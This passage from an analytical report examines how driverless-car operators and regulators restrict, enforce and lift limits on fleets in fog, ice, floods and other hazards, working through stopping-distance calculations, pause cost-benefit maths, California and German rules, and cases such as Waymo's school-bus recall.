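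So far NHTSA has not treated the lack of radar as a defect. A car without radar can be safe in fog if it correctly estimates how far it can see and adjusts its speed. Waymo's car in the San Antonio flood had every kind of sensor and still responded badly to what it detected.

### How fast a car can safely go

A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. Before it starts to brake, it travels for a short delay, t, while the software detects the obstacle and the brakes respond. At speed v it covers a distance of v·t in that time. Braking then has to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². The greatest friction force on a level road is μmg, where μ is again the coefficient of friction. Over a braking distance d:

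½mv² = μmg × d, so d = v²/(2μg)

The mass cancels out, which means that a heavier car does not need a longer distance in this model. Adding the two parts gives the rule:

visible distance ≥ v·t + v²/(2μg)

The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds. A friction coefficient of 0.4 represents a slippery wet road, and 0.1 represents ice.

| Speed | Distance needed at μ = 0.4 | Distance needed on ice |
|---|---|---|
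| 10 mph | 5 metres | 12 metres |
| 25 mph | 22 metres | 69 metres |
| 40 mph | 50 metres | 172 metres |
| 65 mph | 122 metres | 445 metres |

Slowing from 40 to 25 mph cuts the braking distance by more than half. A speed cap is therefore a good restriction for fog on city streets, where the car can still see some way ahead, its tyres have grip and other traffic is also slow. The cap keeps the service running and does not block the road.

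The rule also gives the highest safe speed for a given visibility. With 50 metres of visible road, a car can travel at 40 mph on the wet surface but only 21 mph on ice. The limit is lower on a narrow road where another vehicle may be approaching, since both have to stop within the space between them. If each gets half of the 50 metres, the safe speed on the wet surface falls to about 27 mph.

For driver assistance, the delay has to include the driver's reaction time. According to Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash, a person typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 65 mph on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds will travel 73 metres before braking and another 61 metres before stopping. To prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle, a warning therefore has to come at least 134 metres away, or 4.6 seconds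 before the car would reach it. If the alert sounds one second before impact, the car will hit the vehicle before the driver starts to brake.

### Where slowing down is not enough

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of how far the car can see. Suppose the software estimates 100 metres and chooses the matching speed for the wet road, about 58 mph. If dust has reduced the actual distance to 30 metres, the car will detect a stopped vehicle too late and hit it at about 52 mph. A speed cap that starts when the software detects poor visibility won't help with this failure. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's cars have this problem. An operator can reduce the risk by setting a cap from weather reports or roadside sensors, as long as these cover the right stretch of road. Dust can cut visibility within seconds and may affect only a short stretch.

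A car that slows down in fog can also be hit from behind. Suppose a driverless car slows to 25 mph on a foggy motorway, while a human driver behind it continues at 65 mph and can see only 50 metres. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the gap between them would shrink by about 85 metres before the human driver could slow to 25 mph. The human driver would therefore hit the car while travelling about 37 mph faster than it. Bright rear lights would help by making the car visible from further away, but pausing motorway driving before the fog arrives avoids the problem.

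On an icy downhill road, gravity works against the brakes. On a 6% slope, about 0.06 of the 0.1 friction coefficient is needed to keep the car from speeding up, which leaves only 0.04 for slowing it. A car travelling at 25 mph then needs about 165 metres to stop, compared with 69 metres on level ice. On a 10% slope the brakes cannot slow the car at all, and on anything steeper it will speed up even with its wheels locked.

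Stopping, the usual fallback, is also unreliable on ice, because a stopped car can start to slide or another vehicle can slide into it. If every street home from a hilltop is icy, the car may have no minimal risk condition it can reliably reach. The operator therefore has to remove its cars before the roads freeze.

### Driverless fleets in snow and ice

A fleet operator can prepare for fog and snow in similar ways, by capping speeds, avoiding some roads and running fewer cars. But snow is harder for the driving system to handle. It covers lane markings and moves the apparent edge of the road, and the ruts left by other drivers form lanes that are not on the map. The car then has to follow either the official lane or the other traffic. Snow can also build up on the sensors during a trip, so a car that leaves the depot with a clear view may need heaters, wipers or washers to keep it.

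Grip is harder to judge than visibility. Clear ice can look like wet asphalt to a camera, and a car can measure the road's true friction only when its tyres slip or it brakes. In a fleet, the first car that slips can send a warning to the others, and the operator can close the street. An operator could also have a trained driver test the main routes before service starts, but neither method would detect ice that forms on a bridge an hour later.

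Ordinary test driving produces evidence for winter service slowly. Suppose 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day in a city with ten snowy days a year. They would drive 100,000 miles in snow each winter. If they had no injury crashes in one winter, the rule of three would show only that their true injury-crash rate is probably below 30 per million miles, eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in all weather. The fleet would need eight winters without an injury crash to show that it matched the benchmark.

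An operator can shorten this by testing in several snowy regions and repeating difficult manoeuvres on a closed track. Simulation can add snowy scenes, but engineers must validate its friction model separately, against measurements on fresh snow, packed snow, slush and ice.

Experience in one kind of winter does not fully transfer to another. A city with frequent snow usually has ploughs, salt and drivers with winter tyres. Atlanta, Dallas and Nashville, where Waymo operates, get occasional ice storms that can cover untreated roads within hours. Safe driving on ploughed roads after a foot of snow in a northern city may provide no useful evidence of how a car will handle freezing rain on a Texas bridge.

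In an ice storm, a complete pause is usually best. Forecasters can often warn of freezing rain a day or more ahead, which gives the operator time to finish trips and return its cars to the depot. Waymo acted on a forecast in this way before the San Francisco storms of November 2026. Waiting until the first car slides would be more dangerous, because tow trucks would have to recover the fleet on the same ice.

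### Cars that the maker cannot withdraw

Waymo restricted every car in its flood recall on a single day. Tesla has less control over cars with FSD, because its customers own them and use them for their own trips. It can send software that lowers FSD's top speed, prevents it from starting in fog or switches it off when visibility drops. But when FSD switches off, the car is still on the road, and a person who may have been paying little attention has to drive it through the same fog that blocked the cameras' view.

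This makes a gradual response safer than a sudden one. The software could slow down as soon as its visibility starts to drop, sound an alert while the driver still has several seconds to react, and keep steering until the driver has taken over. If the driver didn't respond, it would have to stop in the safest place available. Preventing FSD from engaging is simpler, but works only for conditions present at the start of the trip.

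It is uncertain how much protection the driver adds in fog, since a sleeping driver would be no help. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends, and there is no evidence that poor visibility caused the crash. A month earlier, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, CNA reported. Videos posted online cannot show how common this is.

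Tesla also runs driverless taxis in Austin, where it has the same options as Waymo. If fog covered the city, Tesla could keep every taxi at the depot. But a customer with FSD could still drive into the fog, and Tesla would have to rely on the car to recognise the problem and the customer to respond.

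## How a restriction is decided, enforced and lifted

Before the San Francisco storms of November 2026, Waymo checked the forecast, judged the danger great enough to justify stopping service, and took its cars off the road without setting a time for their return. Most restrictions follow the same sequence, though operators often have much less time. The operator usually makes the decisions itself, and a regulator steps in when it no longer trusts the operator's measures.

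### The signals

Operators learn of hazards from several sources, which differ mainly in how much warning they give:

| Signal | Usual warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Hours to days | Covers a whole city, where many streets will stay safe |
| Official flood or storm warning | Minutes to hours | May come after the water |
| Road-closure data | Days, for planned works | Omits closures that crews or police improvise |
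| Message from an emergency official | None, but the location is exact | The official needs time to send it |
| Report from one of the cars | None for that car, minutes for the others | The car has to recognise the hazard |
| Rise in requests for remote assistance | Minutes at most | Reveals that cars are in trouble but not always why |

A late signal can still justify a narrow restriction. If one car reports water on a street, the operator can close that street to the rest of the fleet for 15 minutes while a remote assistant checks the camera images. A false alarm then causes only a few detours. Closing a whole city would be excessive without a second report or an official warning.

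Complaints from the public are slower and less complete. A California State Assembly document quotes an assessment that reported stoppages in San Francisco were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came late at night, when few people were on the streets to notice. Under the 2026 rules in its *Order to Adopt*, the California DMV can still demand information from a company after a credible report from the public, including one on a publicly accessible website.

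### Getting the restriction to the cars

To enforce a restriction, an operator can delete roads from the map its cars use to plan routes, or set the routing software to avoid them unless there is no alternative. It can also cap the cars' speed, refuse new trips or call cars back to the depot.

These measures take effect at different speeds. Deleting a road from the map keeps out any car that has not yet turned onto it, but a car already there needs a separate instruction to leave. Refusing new trips empties the streets only as fast as passengers reach their destinations. Calling cars back usually takes longest. If 300 cars are out and the depot can admit five a minute, the last car will get in after an hour at the earliest. If a flood warning comes 30 minutes before the water, at least 150 cars will still be out when the water arrives, so the operator also needs places on high ground where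 cars can park.

A car that loses its connection will not receive the new map. The California DMV therefore requires companies to monitor the link to each driverless car continuously, to use a redundant communications network, and to describe what the car does if the link fails. For example, an operator could program a car to finish its trip and park if it receives no update for ten minutes.

Emergency officials in California can also impose an exclusion themselves, through a method called emergency geofencing. Since July 2026, a company that receives an electronic message marking out an area has had two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it. The official sets how long the exclusion lasts. According to the California DMV, cars already inside must leave, and a violation can get the company's permit restricted or suspended.

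The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car stuck in traffic may be unable to. During the Chinatown fire of December 2025, such an exclusion could have kept other Waymo cars away, but it might not have moved a car already waiting for an assistant. Cities also have to prepare, because a company can take up to 30 business days to give officials what they need to start sending the messages.

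### Limits from a forecast and limits the car detects

A limit based on a forecast applies to every car before any of them reaches the hazard. It does not depend on the cars' sensors, but it covers streets that turn out to be safe and misses hazards that nobody predicted. A limit triggered by what a car detects on the road is more precise. However, it takes effect only when the car is already close to the danger, and it fails if the software misjudges the scene, as NHTSA suspects happened in the Tesla crashes.

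Detecting a restricted condition late is a particular problem during a trip. Suppose an operator bars driving when visibility is below 200 metres, and fog reduces visibility below that limit while a car is crossing a long bridge. If the car stopped immediately to comply, other drivers might not see it in time to avoid hitting it.

Two thresholds would be safer than one. When visibility falls to 400 metres, the car could stop accepting trips and start looking for somewhere to park, and it would have to be parked by the time visibility reached 200 metres. If visibility falls by 20 metres a minute, the car has ten minutes to park, enough to drive about four miles at 25 mph. The right gap between the thresholds depends on how quickly conditions worsen and how far apart the safe stopping places are.

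In California, a permit applicant must list the conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, explain how it identifies bad weather that should make a car stop, and describe how a car responds outside its operational design domain. The California DMV accepts several responses, including moving a safe distance from traffic or continuing until the car reaches a place where it can make a controlled stop. The rule requires companies to describe the response, but it does not guarantee that every road will have such a place.

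### Shrinking the domain during a trip

The car's condition can also change during a drive. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed that the permitted domain should shrink when this happens. As Brettin and colleagues summarise the idea, a car enters a degraded mode when a sensor failure reduces its detection range. It may then continue only in a "restricted operational domain", a subset of the conditions it was designed for.

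Engineers have to work out in advance what the car can still do after each kind of loss. An invented set of rules might look like this:

| Loss of capability | Smaller domain |
|---|---|
| Long-range lidar fails | Roads with limits up to 40 mph |
| Mud blocks a side camera | Routes without lane changes or turns towards that side |
| Connection to remote assistants is lost | No new trips, and no roadworks |
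| Backup braking computer fails | Only the route to the nearest safe stopping place |

A table like this can be too permissive when two problems occur together. The stopping-distance rule for fog, with the same half-second delay, gives the following maximum speeds:

| Detection range | Slippery wet road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 58 mph | 30 mph |
| 50 metres | 40 mph | 21 mph |

Engineers who considered each problem separately would have set a limit of 40 mph for the shorter range and 30 mph for ice. A car facing both would apply the lower limit of 30 mph but could safely drive at only 21 mph. The rules therefore have to cover combinations, or the car has to calculate its limit from its current range and grip.

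Koopman and others have proposed dividing the domain into many small ones, each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower and more careful driving on icy roads. Either method works only if the car detects that something has changed. The San Antonio flood recall did not describe a sensor failure, so a rule triggered by lost sensors would probably not have changed that car's domain.

### A separate domain for remote operation

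Developers often use the quality of the mobile network to decide where a remote operator can help. Brettin and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee a connection, because it depends on masts and network traffic outside the developer's control. They propose a separate domain for remote operation, limited to places where a dedicated system on the car could still stop it in a minimal risk condition if it lost contact.

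Under this proposal, a car should not enter roadworks, even with a perfect connection, unless it could stop safely halfway through without help. This is stricter than the approach of Colwell and colleagues, which lets a degraded car continue its trip. It also departs from the international standard ISO 23793-1, which treats the stopping manoeuvre as part of the driving system. So far the proposal is based on reasoning and a worked example, not on road trials.

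Gaps in network coverage can still divide the area where remote driving is possible into patches, which Hans and Walter call "ODD-Islands". They suggest that the automated system could drive across the gaps while remote drivers deal with complicated scenes elsewhere. But if roadworks lie in a gap, neither the automated system nor a remote driver may be able to handle them, in which case the operator has to route its cars around the area.

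### Measuring confidence while driving

Some researchers want the car to continuously estimate how reliable its software is. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces the conditions that could cause it. It connects fog, rain, light and speed with uncertainty about the object-detection software in a Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as new measurements arrive. The result is a confidence score and a measure of that score's uncertainty. An operator could use such a score to slow the car before its software fails.

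The method's test case is automated valet parking, which is much simpler than city driving. The paper uses simulation results to refine the boundaries of the domain automatically, and the resulting rules show why people should check limits that software learns from data. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same light if the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain, the rules allow driving when visibility is up to about 2.6 km but not when it is better, assuming that they measure fog as visibility in metres, as the paper does elsewhere. A car that followed them could keep driving in thick fog and stop when the fog cleared.

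Christensen and colleagues score conditions by how close they are to recorded ones, and treat a car as outside its domain when the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using a "false-exclusion budget", the share of acceptable conditions that the method may wrongly exclude. With a budget of 1%, a fleet would face a needless restriction in about 100 of every 10,000 minutes of acceptable conditions.

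This budget does not limit how many dangerous conditions the method accepts. Engineers can supply examples they know are outside the domain, and the method shrinks the accepted region until every example scores below a set maximum. An operator could add the San Antonio flood as an example. That would exclude very similar conditions, but a flood with different measurements might still be accepted.

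### When a pause is worth its cost

An operator deciding whether to pause has to compare two expected costs. Let p be the chance of a serious failure if service continues, H the harm that the failure would cause, and C the cost of pausing. If a pause would prevent the failure, it is worthwhile when:

pH > C, or p > C/H

If the harm from a failure is 1,000 times the cost of pausing, the operator should pause whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 pauses will look unnecessary afterwards because nothing would have gone wrong. An operator who pauses 100 times has about a 90% chance of preventing no failures (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), even though each pause was the right decision.

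A run of uneventful pauses is therefore weak evidence that an operator is too cautious. By the rule of three, if 100 pauses pass without a dangerous event, the chance of one in any given pause is probably below 3%, but that limit is still 30 times the threshold. The operator can learn more by checking which roads flooded during the pauses.

The cost of a pause includes the risk from trips that move to human drivers. Suppose that a one-day pause cancels 5,000 trips of five miles each, at a cost of $50,000 to the company and its passengers. The accident it might prevent would cost $50 million, so the threshold is again 0.1%. Half the passengers switch to human-driven cars and the others stay at home. At the injury-crash rates in Waymo's comparison, the calculation is:

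Human drivers: 12,500 miles × 3.77 per million = 0.047 crashes

Driverless cars, without a pause: 25,000 miles × 0.67 per million = 0.017 crashes

The pause adds about 0.03 injury crashes. If each costs $500,000, this adds $15,000 to the cost of the pause and raises the threshold to 0.13%. The correction is small here but could be much larger for a pause that continues for months after the hazard has passed. It is also uncertain, because Waymo's crash rates come mostly from ordinary conditions. During a flood or an ice storm, human drivers may crash more often than usual, and nobody knows how often driverless cars would crash.

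When California barred Waymo from motorways, the company cited its lower rate of serious crashes, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This is a stronger argument against a full pause than against a motorway ban, because Waymo's comparison excludes motorways and the company could still carry many of the affected passengers on slower roads. CBS News reported that its service on ordinary streets continued at more than half a million trips a week.

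The option of a narrower restriction also affects the decision. Suppose that closing flood-prone roads costs a tenth as much as a full pause and removes 80% of the risk. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, with the cost of a full pause set at 1 and the harm at 1,000:

| Chance of serious failure | No restriction | Flood-prone roads closed | Full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1 |
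| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 1 |

A full pause is now the best choice only when the risk is above 0.45%, because closing some roads costs less when the risk is lower. This depends on the operator knowing which roads flood. If the closures removed only 20% of the risk, the threshold for a full pause would fall back to about 0.11%. An operator that is new to a city, or whose cars have just failed for an unknown reason, therefore has good reason to pause the whole service.

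### Company committees and the federal regulator

At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict the fleet, while a Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall. The board decided on the June 2026 motorway recall 20 days after the committee restricted motorway driving. Such a delay is less worrying when a restriction is already keeping the cars away from the hazard.

The committee set different conditions for lifting its two spring restrictions, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. In April it required measures that improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures, and in May it required the company to identify the root causes and address them appropriately. The April condition was easier to meet, because a better list of closures might satisfy it even if nobody knew why the cars had driven past the signs. The filing does not name the committee's members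 or give the test results they relied on to lift either restriction.

An internal committee has the fullest data and can act overnight. But its company loses revenue while the cars are parked, and outsiders cannot check how the committee values possible harm. Two committees that agreed on the chance of a flood could still reach opposite decisions if one valued the harm at 1,000 times the cost of a pause and the other at 100 times.

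NHTSA works mainly through investigations and recalls, and does not issue operating permits. In the June motorway recall, Waymo began returning cars to motorways a week before it filed its detailed description of the remedy. NHTSA can investigate if a remedy seems inadequate, but by then the cars may have been back on the road for weeks.

### California's targeted powers

The California DMV can stop automated cars directly because they need its permit. According to an undated California State Assembly document, the DMV had taken only two actions against manufacturers since it began authorising driverless cars.

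The 2026 rules let the California DMV impose operational restrictions when a full suspension is unnecessary. The DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, exclude certain places, road types or weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. This list is not exhaustive. It omits speed caps, for example, which the DMV's announcement of the rules includes among its new powers.

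How quickly the DMV can act depends on its reason:

| Reason | When the measure takes effect | Hearing, if the company requests one |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk of an accident or injury | After 30 days' written notice | Before the measure takes effect |
| Imminent hazard | Immediately | Within 21 days, with the measure still in force |
| Misrepresented safety information | Immediately | Within 21 days, with the measure still in force |
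| Open federal recall of the driving system | Immediately, for the recalled cars | Within 21 days, with the measure still in force |

The DMV based its November 2026 motorway order on an imminent hazard. Its power to suspend recalled cars could allow a much broader restriction. Waymo's flood recall apparently still had no final remedy on the public file in early December, so the DMV could probably have suspended all the recalled cars operating in California. Using this power is discretionary, and the DMV did not use it. Even so, the power may discourage companies from reporting a defect early, since filing a recall exposes their cars to suspension.

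A company generally needs no permission to keep its cars off a road, but it must get the DMV to approve an amended permit before it adds an area or type of road, raises the cars' maximum speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restricted condition listed in the permit. It therefore has to ask before dropping a weather limit written into its permit, but can lift the same limit alone if it keeps it only in its approved scope of operation. This makes informal limits quick to adopt, but gives companies a reason to keep them out of the permit.

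Paid passenger services also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the DMV's new rules do not change the Commission's requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In January 2026, Waymo asked the Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. In May, Waymo added information on protecting riders during "operational disruptions". The Commission approved the request on 14 August, more than six months after the application, according to its *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026).

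### Germany's approach

Germany's law on autonomous driving created the role of technical supervisor. Hans and Walter explain that under the AFGBV, the regulation that sets out the role's duties for Level 4 vehicles, this person is responsible for compliance with traffic law but does not have to watch the cars constantly. The California rules described above place the main duties on the company that holds the permit.

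A newer German regulation covers remotely driven cars and closely resembles the AFGBV, according to Brettin and colleagues. It requires a defined operating domain, based mostly on geography but also on network coverage, weather, time and traffic. The car must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, though the regulation does not specify in detail how.

These provisions concern permission to start driving and do not settle what an operator would have to prove after a failure. Hans and other researchers have proposed a procedure that partly fills this gap for remotely driven cars. The operator checks a region's roads, mobile network and remote staff before adding it to the service, then monitors it for changes. If something changes, the car enters a minimal risk state until the operator has reassessed the situation. The region would presumably have to pass the same kinds of check as before.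 The operator would, however, be judging its own evidence.

### The evidence needed for a restart

A California rule requires the state's DMV to lift a restriction once the company has submitted data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies and the DMV is satisfied. The rule sets no required mileage, maximum failure rate or deadline. A single figure would not suit every hazard, but without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the DMV has asked for enough.

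By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that its cars fail at fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. If test cars with specialists behind the wheel encountered 20 closures a night, this would take 150 nights. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 closures. If the operator changed the software halfway through, it would have to justify counting the earlier results.

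Closed tracks and simulation can provide many more trials, as long as they reproduce the missing cones, confusing traffic and police vehicles that caused the original failures. The DMV could also lift a motorway ban in stages, first allowing a few driverless cars at quiet times and then a larger fleet. A small fleet limits the harm from a mistake, but it meets fewer closures, so each stage has to last longer to produce as much evidence.

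## Whether the restrictions worked, and what they cost

The simplest way to judge a restriction is to check whether the same failure happened again, either while the restriction was in force or after new software had replaced it. The table shows this for the main cases and also for a defect involving school buses. "Fleet capacity" means the operator's ability to help all the cars that need it at the same time.

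| Condition | What failed | Restriction or remedy | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian thrown into the car's lane (Cruise, 2023) | Perception and choice of response | Permit suspension, then new software | No known case, but Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service |
| City-wide power cut (Waymo, 2025) | Fleet capacity | Late pause, then fewer requests for confirmation | No similar power cut reported, but cars got stuck in crowds in July 2026 |
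| Floodwater (Waymo, 2026) | Choice of response in San Antonio, possibly perception in Atlanta | Exclusion of faster roads when floods were likely, city-wide pauses, new software | Cars got stuck again in Atlanta and San Francisco, perhaps for other reasons |
| Closed motorway lanes (Waymo, 2026) | Perception, choice of response or both | Motorway restrictions, then new software | Yes, in May and again in the autumn |
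| Police directing traffic at a junction (Waymo, 2026) | Choice of response | New software, no known restriction | No further collision known |
| Fog, glare and dust (Tesla, 2023 onwards) | Perception, as NHTSA suspects | New software, no known restriction | Unclear, because Tesla's release dates are not public |
| Fault in the operator's own system (Baidu, 2026) | Fleet-wide system, as police suspect | None confirmed | Unknown |
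| Stopped school buses (Waymo, 2025) | Choice of response, later also remote assistance | New software | Yes |

### Too narrow, too late or not a lasting repair

A restriction is too narrow if the next failure happens outside its limits. Waymo told NHTSA that its flood restriction barred driving in conditions with a raised risk of meeting a "flooded, higher-speed roadway", so a car could still reach deep water on a slow street. The Atlanta flood may have exposed that gap, depending on whether Waymo classed North Avenue as a higher-speed road. The motorway measures of April 2026 seem to have had a similar weakness. They followed failures at closed ramps, but the May entries were through gaps between cones.

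An operator can broaden its restrictions, but this reduces service. If it has no reliable map of which streets flood, it can avoid every flooded street only by suspending service across the whole city, as Waymo did in several places that May.

A restriction can also have the right limits but start too late. During the flood on 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service only after at least five cars were stuck. In the blackout, it paused nearly an hour after requests for help surged. A wider pause would have achieved little on either day, but an earlier one might have kept some cars out of trouble. Five days after the flood, Waymo withdrew its cars before the next storm arrived.

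The three entries into a closed lane on 9 November fit neither description, because a restriction aimed at closed lanes was already in force. The restriction probably failed because Waymo did not know about that closure or because the cars did not recognise it.

A software fix has failed if cars running it repeat the old behaviour, as they did on motorways in the autumn. A failed fix can be more dangerous than a narrow restriction, because the operator usually lifts the restriction once it trusts the software. In June, Waymo began returning cars to motorways nine days after it started installing the update. If the fix is incomplete, the whole fleet is then exposed to the hazard again without the restriction.

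### The school-bus recall as a test of a remedy

Drivers in the United States must stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to pick up or drop off children. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Austin school district later documented 19 similar violations, one of them while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

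Automated cars encounter school buses far more often than floods or blackouts, so a fix for school buses can be judged sooner. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters each week, Education Week (2026) reported. If a fleet met 3,000 stopped buses in a week without a violation, then by the rule of three it probably fails at fewer than one in 1,000. Collecting as much evidence about a flood fix might take years.

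The defect came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road. Waymo told NHTSA in recall report 25E084 that the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and that the first known case occurred on 22 September.

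Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these violations. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized traffic flow over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

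The Austin school district also asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). That would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and refused (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The school district's police chief said Waymo did not accept the district's risk assessment (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, 2025). By then, the district had recorded at least one more violation since the software update.

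Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane street in Austin. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop signs were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

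The car had stopped correctly and moved only after it received a wrong answer. The case therefore shows that fixing one cause was not enough to prevent the violation, not that the November software had failed to fix the original fault. The violation happened at 7.55 am, when the restriction Waymo had refused would have kept the car off the street.

A much narrower measure might also have worked: programming Waymo's cars to wait until the bus retracted its signs, even if an assistant told them to proceed. The delay would be short at a real stop, which usually ends when the children have crossed or boarded. But a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one might wait indefinitely, so the operator would still need a careful way to release it, perhaps by having two assistants check the images.

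On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, and a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

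Because the periods before and after the remedy differ in length, "most" could describe either a fall or a rise in the weekly rate of incidents. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 40 of them in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update, or five a week. If the other 60 were spread over the 51 weeks until the query opened, the rate fell to about 1.2 a week. If all 60 happened by the end of March, it fell only to about 3.1. If instead 80 of the 100 came after the update and before the end of March, the rate rose from 2.5 to 4.2 a week.

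Even in the most favourable version, there would still be 60 violations after a remedy intended to end them. Their causes would still matter, and NHTSA's query is meant to determine whether they came from the old fault, remote assistants or something else.

### Which restriction fits which hazard

A simple formula helps to match restrictions to hazards:

Expected harm = N × e × f × H

N is the number of cars on the road, e is the chance that each car meets the hazard, f is the chance that it responds wrongly, and H is the harm from each wrong response. Shrinking the fleet reduces N, excluding roads reduces e, and better software should reduce f. Lowering speed can reduce both f and H, but only for some hazards.

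Poor visibility is one of them. Fog may cover every route in a city, so e is hard to reduce without pausing service completely. Slowing reduces f because the car can stop within the distance it can see. It also reduces H, since a car at 25 mph has 39% of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph. Slowing is therefore the natural restriction for moderate fog on city streets.

Stopping is a poor choice if traffic behind continues at motorway speed, or if the road is icy and steep. Stopping for fog also requires detecting it, which NHTSA suspects Tesla's software failed to do.

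Slowing down helps much less in floodwater, because water can lift a car or push it sideways however slowly the car is moving. Keeping cars away from the water reduces e directly. It also means the software doesn't have to estimate depth and current, which is difficult.

Exclusion works less well for streets that nobody expected to flood. It can also leave cars with no permitted route out of a neighbourhood if an operator closes every low road around it. Those cars need permission to leave before the water arrives, or a place to park on higher ground.

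Fleet size matters more in blackouts and large crowds than the formula implies. If 40% fewer cars drive through a flooded area, about 40% fewer should get stuck, but in the earlier example of cars queuing for remote assistance, the same 40% cut, from 800 cars to 480, eliminated the queue. For a planned event such as fireworks, an operator can also exclude the surrounding streets.

Stopping in the lane is usually harmful when other people need the road. It delayed an ambulance during the blackout, and it blocked the shallowest lane past a flooded San Francisco junction. These cases suggest that an automated vehicle should leave junctions and main routes before it stops.

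Waymo's school-bus defect and Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian show the danger of requiring cars always to get out of the way. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because they gave too much weight to getting out of the way. Cruise's car moved off with a woman underneath it to reach what its software treated as a better stopping place. A car should stay where it is if someone may be trapped under it, if children may be crossing, or if a police officer has told it to stop. It should also stop in the lane if the only way forward is through deep water.

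Whether a stopped car should move out of the way depends partly on how long the stop will last. Waiting for a school bus delays traffic only briefly and ends with a clear signal, but there is no predictable end to a wait for an overloaded remote assistant. In that case, the car should look for somewhere out of the way as soon as it can move safely.

### What the restrictions cost

Passengers notice a restriction most when it starts during their trip. After the Atlanta flood, Waymo credited Rachael Knudsen for her ride and sent a human driver to take her home, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). If Waymo had paused service earlier, she would have avoided the flood but needed other transport.

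There are no public figures for how many trips Waymo's pauses have cancelled. Waymo provides half a million trips a week, so if a quarter of them are in the Bay Area, a full day's pause there cancels roughly 18,000. The pause of 18 November covered San Francisco, the Peninsula to its south and the South Bay, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, although the known stranded cars were in San Francisco. Some of the cancelled trips would have been on roads that stayed passable.

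World Journal reported that by the time the later Thanksgiving pause began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, though they still expected unusually high tides. The milder forecast made the pause look less worthwhile, but it didn't make the pause a mistake, because Waymo had to decide before it knew how the storm would develop.

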